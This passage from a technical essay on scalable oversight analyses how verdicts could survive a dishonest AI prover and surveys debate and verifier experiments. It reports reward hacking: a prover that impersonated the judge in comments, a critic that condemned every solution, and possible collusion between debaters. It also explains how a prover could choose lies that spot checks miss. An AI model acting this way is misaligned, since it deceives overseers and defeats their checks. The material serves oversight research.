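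*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compared search methods on the similar problem of finding a few data points whose removal reverses the slope of a fitted line. In one example, 1,000 points slope downward, but a single extreme point makes the fitted line slope upward. A popular approximation picked one of the ordinary points and predicted that no single removal could reverse the slope. In another example, reversing the slope required removing ten outliers together from 1,010 points. Methods that scored each point separately and added up the scores missed them, because each outlier hid the effect of the others. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) also reports that such approximations systematically underestimate the effect of sets of points.

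A greedy search that recalculated the line after each removal found all ten. It passed every test that Huang and colleagues ran on realistic data, and they could make it fail only with specially constructed data. This is less reassuring for oversight, because a dishonest prover may have written the work under review and could construct such data.

If a search finds a set that changes the verdict, and the program confirms this by recomputing, the case is fragile, however crude the search was. Broderick and colleagues make the same point about deleted data, where rerunning the analysis without the chosen points shows that the worst case is at least that bad. If a greedy search finds no such set, the case may still be fragile, because the search could have missed one.

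For short procedures, the program can try every possibility. With 40 answers, there are 760,098 ways to change between one and five of them, which a computer can tally quickly. If none changes the verdict, it is robust to any five errors, a margin of at least 12.5 percent. Larger tasks have too many combinations to try them all.

Integer programming can often avoid trying every combination of changes. The team writes "change as few answers as possible so that the verdict changes" as an optimization problem with whole-number choices, and a solver rules out large groups of possibilities at once. Even if the solver stops early, its partial result can be useful. For example, it may have proved that at least 12 changes are necessary, while the smallest set it has found has 20. In that case, 11 errors cannot change the verdict. Integer programming methods don't always give exact answers, so the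 team should rely only on what the solver has proved. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, one such program missed the decisive points in all three constructed examples unless it started from the solution to an easier version of the problem.

The dual linear program for the sensitivity ρ also bounds how many errors it takes to change the verdict, because its weights must add up to at least 1 in every verdict-changing set. For the report with 85 points, the best weight for each item it meets is the item's points divided by 26, so ρ is 85/26, or about 3.3. No weight is larger than 10/26, so the weights of two answers can't add up to 1, which proves that no two errors can change the verdict. Any weights that satisfy every constraint give a valid upper limit on ρ, even if they aren't the best possible. Items with the same points are interchangeable, so checking the constraints takes only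 780 combinations of favorable answers.

### Spot checks for a clear pass and a near-tie

Another report scores 62 points by meeting three 10-point items, eight 3-point items and eight 1-point items. A single false answer about a 3-point item would make it pass when it should fail, so its margin is zero. The table shows how much checking each record needs if the judge is perfectly consistent.

| | Record of 85 points | Record of 62 points |
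|---|---|---|
| Fewest false answers that could hide a failing report | 3 | 1 |
| Margin | 5% | 0 |
| Sensitivity ρ | 3.3 | 13.7 |
| Uniform spot checks for a 95% chance of finding a lie | 25 | 38 |
| Draws weighted by the linear program for the same chance | 9 | 40 |
| Checks that settle the verdict with certainty | 11 | 17 |

Uniform checks do badly even for the clear pass, because they give a 1-point item as much effort as a 10-point one. Unequal weights, as in the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, reduce the number of checks from 25 to nine, or fewer if a draw repeats an item the judge has already checked.

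But sampling seems unnecessary, given the last row of the table. To confirm the claim of 85 points, a judge can check all four 10-point items and seven of the 3-point items. If the report meets all eleven, it has 61 points and passes, whatever the other answers are. This takes 11 judgments, two more than the weighted draws, and leaves no chance of error. For the near-tie, she needs 17 judgments, fewer than either kind of sampling requires.

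Sampling becomes worthwhile on longer rubrics. If the team split every item into ten, each worth a tenth as much, nine weighted draws would still be enough for a record of 85 points, while being certain would take 107 judgments. A team that wants to know whether a protocol saves work should therefore measure long procedures as well as short ones.

Questions without a settled answer reduce these margins. The team can measure the reduction by rerunning the search and letting the prover choose the answer to every question on which the team's experts disagreed. If the report of 85 points includes one disputed 10-point item, a prover needs only two definite lies.

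### When answers change the later questions

When the list of questions is fixed, all these searches reuse the logged answers and require no more human time. An adaptive procedure takes more of it, because a changed answer can lead to new questions that the judges must answer.

Suppose the first five answers determine the wording of the other 35 questions. Changing one early answer at a time produces five new sets of questions, or 175 more judgments per case. Covering every combination of the five takes 31 new sets, or 1,085 more judgments per case. For 100 cases, that is 108,500 judgments on top of the original 4,000. With 20 early answers, a single case could have over a million sets.

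An AI model can reduce the number of human judgments the search needs by predicting how people would answer the new questions. When the model predicts that one early lie would change the verdict, the judges answer the 35 questions on that path themselves. If the verdict still changes, they have proved the case fragile with only 35 judgments. If no predicted path changes the verdict, the result is as inconclusive as any failed heuristic search, since the model may have wrongly predicted the answers on a path that would change it.

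The team could also limit what it tries to prove by having judges confirm the five early answers in full for every case and measuring robustness only for the questions that follow. The margin then holds only if overseers also do this full check in every case in practice.

### Planting errors to test the protocol

A large margin shows that a prover would have to tell many lies, but not that people would catch them. The team therefore also has to test the protocol with known errors. It could take 100 sound reports, add enough defects to a copy of each to make it fail, and have a prover claim that every copy passes.

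The planted defects must be real and serious. In *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models notice flaws in machine-learning experiments, human reviewers compared the original design with the altered one and chose the sounder. They were then told the flaw and judged whether it was fair and consequential. The same check would remove planted errors that experts consider harmless.

The team should plant some errors by deleting information as well as some by inserting it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, where Litvak had removed information from a paper. If the rubric has no question about the missing information, the team should count a missed omission as a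 failure of the procedure, not of the spot checks.

Planted errors measure only false acceptances, the unsound reports that pass. To measure false rejections, the team also needs the sound copies. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used unaltered papers this way. It found that 67 percent of the mathematical errors that leading AI reviewers reported in machine-learning papers were clearly false alarms, compared with 3 percent of their more general criticisms. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer could have scored well in that test by objecting to almost everything.

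An unaltered paper may also contain real, unnoticed mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) checked by hand all 316 possible mistakes that an AI system reported in 60 published papers, and separately measured how many of 90 planted mistakes the system found. A team that assumed every published paper was sound would have counted some correct objections as false alarms.

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting an unsound report and rejecting a sound one. If 90 percent of reports are sound, an overseer who approves everything is right 90 percent of the time. The team should therefore report the rate of each error and the number of cases used to measure it. Even if the protocol catches all 100 unsound reports in a test, the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

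Judges also need to work as they would outside the experiment. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, told an AI reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were in the briefs it was checking. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none. People may react less strongly, but judges who know that half the reports contain planted errors will probably be more careful than in ordinary work.

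### A prover that chooses its own lies

A researcher who plants errors by hand may choose ones that are too easy to find. Searching for the smallest set of answers that would change the verdict gives a harder test, because a prover can lie about exactly those answers. For the hardest test, the team trains a model and rewards it whenever an unsound report passes. This model can choose which answers to falsify and write the report so that a judge who rechecks a false answer is likely to accept that answer. Training takes thousands of attempts, so the team would have to train the model against simulated judges and keep its human judges for the final test.

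The theory predicts that such a prover will get through at most 4.6 percent of the time if at least three of its 40 answers must be false and a consistent judge rechecks 25 at random. If it got through in 15 of 100 cases, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The random checks would have reached false answers that the judges then accepted, and more checks by the same judges would not solve that problem.

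The protocol also needs baselines that use the same amount of human time. Given 30 minutes per report, one group of judges could read the report and decide. A second group could answer 15 randomly chosen questions without seeing the prover's answers, and estimate the score from those. A third would use the protocol and spend its 15 judgments on rechecking the prover's record. The 30 minutes must include reading the background that each question requires, since someone who judges isolated passages may have to read half the report anyway. Assigning reports to the groups at random would keep one method from getting the easier reports.

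If the direct readers catch as many unsound reports as the protocol does, the prover's record added nothing. If the second group does as well as the third, the cases probably weren't close enough for a record to matter.

When giving both methods equal time isn't practical, Lijo suggests reporting how serious a missed defect must be for the slower method to be the better choice. A method that saves 18 minutes per report but lets through three more defective reports in every hundred is worth using only if each of those extra reports takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. A report that could lead to a dangerous drug approval would surely do more harm than the loss of 600 minutes.

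### How reliable is reliable enough

Researchers disagree about what an experiment on oversight should show. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes says she wants well-trained, informed judges to study each case in depth, and experimenters to ask whether the judges reached the right answer "with very high reliability". The usual alternative is to ask whether a protocol beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Barnes objects that this requires so many cases that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

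The sample sizes support this objection. An experiment needs about 1,470 judgments in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60 to 65 percent. But 29 correct verdicts in a row show, at 95 percent confidence, that judges are right more than 90 percent of the time. A team can spend a day on each of 29 cases, so it can test long cases, which leave the most room for obfuscated arguments.

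Barnes's view comes partly from debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, which *Writeup* describes. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues first planned to collect many quick judgments from online workers and compare them with two baselines, but they worried that the workers would rush. When they switched to very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate, the debates still didn't work reliably, so careless judges had not been the only problem.

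The researchers then aimed for more than 90 percent correct verdicts, with at most ten minutes of judging time. Their questions were short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Whenever a debate failed, they identified the trick that had misled the judge, changed the rules to prevent it and tried again. If the rules began to work, they planned to test them with harder questions and outside critics. This process showed that dishonest debaters were exploiting ambiguous words, a cause of failure that an average accuracy score would not have revealed.

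In the same discussion, Irving agreed that later experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now asks researchers for small trial experiments that would improve the design of human studies. It also wants a dataset of questions on which a dishonest system could win by obfuscation, so that experimenters could test that weakness directly rather than rely on it arising by chance.

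There is still a good case for large, cheap samples. Twenty-nine hand-picked puzzles show little about the range of work that overseers will face, and a test of 30 cases has about a 74 percent chance of missing a failure that affects 1 percent of cases. Showing that judges are right more than 99.9 percent of the time takes about 3,000 correct verdicts in a row. Large samples also let researchers compare many protocols on the same questions. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) provides a software library for doing this with any labeled set of questions and any pair of AI models as agent and judge.

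*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 human judges, enough for each person to judge only one debate, so nobody's answer depended on an earlier one. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain, but the protocol still failed by Barnes's standard, since a judge who is wrong more than two times in five cannot supervise anything important. More than 75,000 decisions from AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, so cheap AI judges can't simply replace people in these experiments.

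Barnes's standard is the better starting point for testing a protocol against a deceptive prover. A prover that finds one reliable trick can keep reusing it, so an improvement on average cases gives little protection. For measuring margins, however, a large sample of routine cases is more useful than a few difficult ones, because the team wants to know how margins are spread across ordinary work, and the search takes little extra work once the judges have answered the questions.

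### Results that would count against robustness

Chen and colleagues expect that verdicts based on human judgment don't depend on a few answers. This is the robustness hypothesis. The team should decide before the search which results would contradict it. For example, the team could reject the hypothesis for its task if changing one or two answers is enough to pass more than a fifth of the reports that should fail. A dishonest prover would lie about these reports, so their margins matter more than those of sound reports.

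Stricter pass marks might fix some of these cases, and the team should test that too. Suppose the team relies on spot checks only for reports that score above 75. If this leaves few dangerous cases but sends 80 percent of reports to full review, the task is robust in a sense, but the spot checks save hardly any work.

Longer tasks could provide stronger evidence against the hypothesis. The team could repeat the search on reports that need 40, 400 and 4,000 judgments. If the smallest set of answers that can change the verdict grows from 3 to about 30 and then 300, the margin stays proportional to the number of judgments. If it stays at 3, the method fails on the large tasks it is meant for.

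The hypothesis rests on the reasoning that people wouldn't trust fragile verdicts, which ordinary judges' mistakes could also contradict. If their mistakes regularly reverse the verdicts on a rubric that an institution already uses, then people do rely on fragile verdicts, and overseers can't assume a procedure is robust just because it is commonly used.

If a deceptive prover beat the protocol on a case with a proven large margin, it would show that the judges had accepted many false answers. This would be a failure of the third premise, reliable judgment, and not evidence against robustness.

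## What experiments with oversight protocols have found

Most experiments so far have tested whether a judge, usually a small language model, gives better verdicts when a second model criticizes the prover's answer. This is a simpler question than whether a protocol can withstand a prover that searches for the decisive lie. The results bear on the third premise, that the judge's answers are reliable enough, and on an assumption behind the debate theorems, that models can learn to play these games well. Only Guan, Kalai and colleagues, in their digit experiment, calculated how many wrong judgments could occur without changing the verdict. None of the debate experiments measured robustness or sensitivity.

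Nearly all experiments with oversight protocols use questions with known answers, such as competition mathematics and programming problems, so that researchers can tell when the judge is wrong. A common baseline is *consultancy*, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer.

### Training models to play as the theory assumes

The theory of prover-estimator debate shows that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. Guan and Hou tried to find them with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a reward. The models debated whether a given answer was right on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the last subclaim in place of a person.

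The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Over up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior barely changed from the untrained model's. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate by the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50 percent.

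Guan and Hou call the failure structural. They argue that the game rewards honesty in theory but ordinary training cannot turn those rewards into learning, and that model size is not the cause. Their evidence is too weak for this conclusion. They updated the prover only once every five rounds, or at most 20 times in a run of 100, and a prover that barely changed can't show what behavior the game's incentives would produce. The small models and shallow debates that they list as limits could also explain all their results, since the estimator has nothing coherent to estimate when a model can't split a claim sensibly.

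The experiment also did not test the problem that prover-estimator debate is meant to solve, because Guan and Hou did not construct arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They assessed stability by whether the subclaims stayed related to the claim above them, which does not measure ρ. For example, an AND of ten relevant subclaims would look coherent and still have a sensitivity of 10.

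Two other teams have trained larger models successfully, which is some evidence that the failure isn't structural, though they used a simpler game without subclaims or probabilities. Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for both debaters and gave them competition mathematics problems. The prover wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model decided whether to accept it. The prover's accuracy rose during training to a level between those reached with consultancy and with training on the correct answers.

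Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, correct or not. In debates with four turns, it first agreed that the solution appeared correct and then denounced it in the final turn, when the prover could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge was rejecting many more correct solutions than before. The results come from one run of each protocol, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

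The prover was able to improve while the judge got worse because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn above-average reward. If the judge accepts 10 percent of correct solutions and 2 percent of incorrect ones, correct solutions still earn more on average. A judge that rejects nearly everything can therefore be good enough for training, even though its verdict on any single solution is almost useless to an overseer.

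Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a larger version of this experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in a well-known American mathematics competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. When they trained the prover without a critic, the judge accepted more and more of its solutions even as fewer of them were correct. For example, the prover learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete.

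With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The prover's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and then stayed near that level instead of falling. The peak was 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the prover was trained on the correct answers. The stability is more useful than the slightly higher peak, because an overseer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall and training should stop.

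This success depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge found persuasive regardless of their content. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, which they acknowledge can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with this limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters to insist that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", as Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They accept a critic that lies because they keep only the prover's first answer after training.

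Two further tests show how much the results depend on the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge did better when given the prover's rebuttal as well as the critique, whereas the rebuttal had made no difference to the stronger judge.

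The judge in this experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, so the gap in ability between judge and prover was much smaller than the gap between people and the systems they may one day have to oversee. Still, the experiment shows that a judge's error rate can rise sharply above the rate measured on an untrained prover's answers as the prover learns what the judge misses.

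### Stronger play without training

A training run can fail because better debating doesn't help or because the training didn't improve the debating. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by generating many moves and selecting those the judge favors. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a smaller model scored the resulting debates.

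A "best-of-10" prover draws ten solutions at random from the pool and submits the one with the highest score. In a pool of 50, the top-ranked solution has about an 18 percent chance of being submitted (1 − (49/50)¹⁰), while one in the middle of the ranking has about a 0.03 percent chance. Raising the number of draws makes the prover better at getting high scores from the judge, and the researchers can do the same separately for the critic.

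One experiment used 28 questions from sets of programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming problems, a prover that selected solutions the judge was likely to accept became less accurate, and adding a critic removed this effect. Using the critic's most damaging critique instead of a random one made no measurable difference. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the formal proofs.

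This seems to conflict with the DeepMind results. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the prover. Both findings could be correct, because reinforcement learning can produce a new trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, while selecting among 50 solutions to one problem can't. A critic that doesn't learn may never expose such a trick. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this difference between selection and reinforcement learning. Its study also used so few questions that it could have missed a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

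*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) goes further and has a program calculate the debaters' moves. The judge is a small image classifier that sees only 4 of the 36 squares of a picture, and the debaters choose which ones. The program can find the best moves by search because there are only 58,905 possible choices. On handwritten digits, the judge is right 60.6 percent of the time with four random squares, but four well-chosen ones would raise this to 99.2 percent. A good protocol should achieve much of that improvement.

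When the judge had learned only from random squares, the share of images for which the consultant ended up claiming the right class fell as the consultant got better at exploiting the judge. The drop was between 3.1 and 22.8 percent, depending on the set of images. With debate, this share stayed about level. But debate was never more than 2.9 percent better than a consultant that picked its squares at random, so the opponent seems mainly to have prevented exploitation.

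The results changed when the judge also learned from the squares the players chose. On handwritten digits, a judge that did not see the players' claims reached 95.8 percent accuracy with consultancy, which uses a single advocate, but only 92.3 percent with the best form of debate. Hiding which debater had revealed which squares lowered the debate figure to 87.0 percent, so the judge was using the fact that the debaters had opposite aims.

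Guan and Hou couldn't tell whether their poor results came from the debate protocol or from weak debaters. In this study the debaters were nearly perfect, which gives some reason to doubt that better-trained debaters alone would make debate superior. However, recognizing a digit from four squares involves no long argument, and debate's theoretical advantage applies only when an argument is too long for the judge to check.

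### Whether a critic helps a weaker judge

Much of the earlier evidence for debate came from tasks in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker models as judges. Debate did better than consultancy but had little advantage over letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training debaters to win made judges more accurate on reading questions, while training a lone consultant to persuade did not.

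Elasky and Nakasako (2026) then obtained mostly negative results on programming tasks and visual puzzles. They let each model choose its own answer instead of assigning it a side. They tested GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 nano as its judge, as well as a pair of small Qwen models. Debate led to less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and more accurate ones in only one. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, without arguments, worked about as well as either method, or better.

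Debate did the most harm when both debaters were wrong. On the programming tasks, the GPT-5 judge recognized this in 11 percent of such cases after a debate and in 62 percent after two separate consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge that sees two confident models answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. This mistake is dangerous in oversight because it leads the overseer to approve bad work.

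In their next study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used one prover and one critic and found a benefit under certain conditions. They tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming and visual puzzles, and their post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added three pairs on mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers. In the last column, the judge saw the prover's answer without any further argument.

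| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
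| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as a success in five of the eight pairs because it beat consultancy. Debate compares less favorably with showing the judge the answer alone. It was ahead by about five points or more in four pairs, roughly level in three and behind in one. For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate looks useful only because the consultant's one-sided arguments made the judge worse.

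In the original five pairs, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and when the judge checked the critic's objections. One programming task asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The prover's program rejected only sums below n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the task and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the program would not reject n = 3 and s = 3, even though the sum must be at least 5, and the judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

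A weaker judge dismissed an equally good objection. The critic correctly noted that a program failed for n = 0, but the judge accepted the program, wrongly stating that it handled this case separately. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed how judges had reached their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge had done some checking of its own for 82 percent of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but for only 31 percent under debate. For the stronger Qwen judge, the figure was close to 100 percent under both.

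Even stronger judges depended heavily on the critic. On the programming tasks, the stronger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of the drop is probably because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge also often just adopts the critic's opinion. Later rounds of argument made little difference, which is consistent with the judge relying on the critic's first opinion.

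A commenter on the post argued that this was hardly debate. The critic could agree with the prover, and both debaters could read the reasoning behind its choice, so he said the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that the setup is not adversarial. They chose it to get a fair comparison with a consultant who also defends its own answer, and they plan to train models under both cooperative and competitive rules.

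The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favors debate. If half the answers are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it approves half of them and about 0.40 when it approves 90 percent. Consultancy makes judges approve more, so it could score lower even if their verdicts were equally informative. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, on which a random guesser scores 50 percent whatever its approval rate. Debate still gained 14.0, 13.1 and 14.3 points in the three successful pairs from the original study. The gains in plain accuracy were smaller, at 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points.

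The benefit therefore appears to be real, but the objection about adversarial play remains. These experiments show that a weak judge does better with advice from a stronger model that has no incentive to lie, whereas debate is supposed to work when an overseer can't count on such advice. The critic in the DeepMind experiment did have an incentive to lie, and it learned to overstate flaws and nitpick.

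In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace debate with collaboration. Two AI consultants who disagree look for the source of their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with debate. One of the two initial answers is always correct in this setup, so a judge who picked between them at random would be right about half the time.

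Their analysis shows that the gain comes from judges accepting answers the consultants agree on. Suppose the consultants agree on the right answer in 60 percent of cases, agree on a wrong one in 25 percent and stay divided in 15 percent. A judge who accepts whatever they agree on, and otherwise guesses, will be right 67.5 percent of the time without understanding anything. The same judge would also accept any lie the consultants agreed to tell.

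Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that debate would be similarly vulnerable to dishonest consultants. This is true if both debaters are dishonest, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that two misaligned models could collude, since debate gives a reliable signal only if each side tries its hardest to win. But if only one debater is dishonest, debate at least gives the honest one a reason to keep objecting, whereas a cooperative method encourages it to compromise.

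### AI models in place of human judges

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to rely on AI judges in training, because nobody can read task attempts that are millions of tokens long. People would design the rules and audit the results. But experiments with AI judges are evidence about human oversight only if models and people respond to debates in similar ways.

Carro and colleagues compared debate with a single AI consultant. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among roughly 90 of the 507 participants; the others took part in different versions of the experiment. Among people who heard from a single consultant,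 accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change too small to be meaningful.

Combining people's answers helped. When small groups voted after reading the debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, the group's answer was right 65.3 percent of the time, up from 45.8 percent before the debate. Discussion among the participants did not improve accuracy further. People also had some sense of when they were right. Answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75 percent of the time, but they made up only 28 percent of all answers.

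These judges would still be much too unreliable for spot checks. If an honest prover recorded only correct answers and the groups disagreed with 34.7 percent of them, an overseer would need about 1,050 group judgments to detect a record with 16 percent false entries, allowing a 5 percent chance of each kind of error. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people know little about, and a good procedure would ask easier ones. But the experiment did not test the kind of small, separate question that a spot check requires.

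Five commercial AI models used as judges were right on 85 to 93 percent of the questions before they read any debate, which makes them poor substitutes for people who don't already know most of the answers. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

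Carro and colleagues instructed some of the models to hold a mistaken belief about the topic, to make them more like the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4 then answered 13.1 percent of the questions correctly before the debate and 8.1 percent afterward. The model may have been following the instruction rather than failing to learn from the debate because, unlike a person with a mistaken belief, it was still under instruction to hold that belief while it read the arguments.

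The experiment doesn't show that people are better judges in general, because the two groups differed in what they knew and in how they came to be wrong. For tasks such as the legal contract, an overseer would have to test AI judges against lawyers on the actual questions in the procedure.

### Learned verifiers and a single prover

Fewer experiments have used a single prover. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained a weak verifier to question a stronger prover model. The verifier learned from labeled examples what to ask and when to accept. One task was a toy problem, deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the names of the points (graph isomorphism). The other was deciding whether code meets its specification.

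The graph problem shows why questions can be more powerful than a written proof. To test the claim that two graphs are different, a verifier can secretly pick one, shuffle the names of its points and ask the prover which graph it was. A powerful prover can always tell if the graphs differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and it has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row. In an earlier design by Anil and colleagues, which Hammond and Adam-Day build on, the prover sends only one message, so the verifier can't ask anything.

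A verifier that learns its questions lacks this guarantee. It may reject nearly all the bad code in a test and still accept bad code that a new prover writes. Hammond and Adam-Day recognize the problem and consider training the verifier to reduce its worst error as well as its average error, but the verifier could still make a worse error on code outside the training examples. Their approach also needs correct labels for training, which an overseer may not have.

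The later digit experiment by Guan, Kalai and colleagues has the guarantee, but its task is artificial. Neither study had a person answer the verifier's questions.

### Verdicts without a procedure

For most verdicts in the debate experiments, a judge reads a solution and a critique and gives one overall opinion. The judge follows no procedure that combines smaller judgments, so a prover has none to falsify, and the experiments could hardly have measured robustness. Guan and Hou did use subclaims, but these were often unrelated to the claim they were supposed to support.

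In mathematics, a false step in a solution doesn't show that the final answer is false. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months. As Kenton and colleagues describe, a judge that finds a flaw in the reasoning may therefore have to solve the whole problem itself to decide whether the final answer is right, which is the work that debate was supposed to spare it.

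Elasky and colleagues now want to use mathematics problems with grading rubrics, which would also let researchers measure margins.

So far, the premises have very unequal support. Experiments have tested the judge's reliability most, but almost always on overall verdicts. The study by Elasky and colleagues used eight pairs of models, and the one by Carro and colleagues used hundreds of people. Only the digit experiment tested a fixed procedure and its robustness together, and it used images selected for their robust votes. In the experiments described here, nobody took an open-ended task, wrote down its procedure, measured its margin and then let a deceptive prover try to get false work past human judges.

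## What it costs to run such a protocol

Even if a task satisfies the first three premises, a protocol is worth running only if it costs less than having an expert review the work. The theory gives little indication of that cost. Chen and colleagues prove that the honest prover runs in polynomial time, which could mean ten times the original computation or ten billion times, and no one has yet implemented their protocols.

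Running the protocol has three costs: computing power to prove that the procedure ran correctly, experts' time for the judgment queries, and model calls to produce the record or conduct the debate. Suppose an hour on a GPU, the kind of processor that runs large AI models, costs $3, and a million tokens (word fragments) of model use costs $10. An expert charges $150 an hour and takes two minutes per judgment, so each judgment costs $5. These round numbers are illustrative, and readers with better figures can scale the results.

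### Proving a simple tally

If the procedure just counts recorded answers, the succinct argument only has to prove that the record matches the root of the hash tree and that the procedure accepts when run on that record. For 10,000 entries of about 1,000 characters each, building the tree takes roughly 170,000 steps of a standard hash function. Guan and colleagues found that Flock, a proof system from 2026, took 4.8 seconds on a single processor core to prove a batch of 262,144 such steps. Proving a checklist of this size should therefore cost less than a cent.

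Overseers who control the machine that runs the prover can reduce proving time by rewinding the model, which means returning it to a saved state before each question. Its answer then can't depend on the other questions, so the hash tree isn't needed. In a test by Guan and colleagues, proving about a million hash steps took 10.6 seconds with rewinding and 19.8 seconds without it. Part of the gain comes from a lower security setting, which is enough because a rewound prover can't retry in private.

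These timings exclude saving and restoring the prover, but restoring a real model means copying its state before every question. The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything outside the part that the verifier rewinds. An agent that can write to a file or send a message could keep a record of the earlier questions.

### Proving what a language model did

The protocol takes far more computation to run when the procedure includes runs of a language model, for example to turn an archive of documents into questions for an expert. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the times that developers report for proving such runs and adds its own measurements of six proof systems. The table gives some of the developers' figures, which come from different hardware and security settings.

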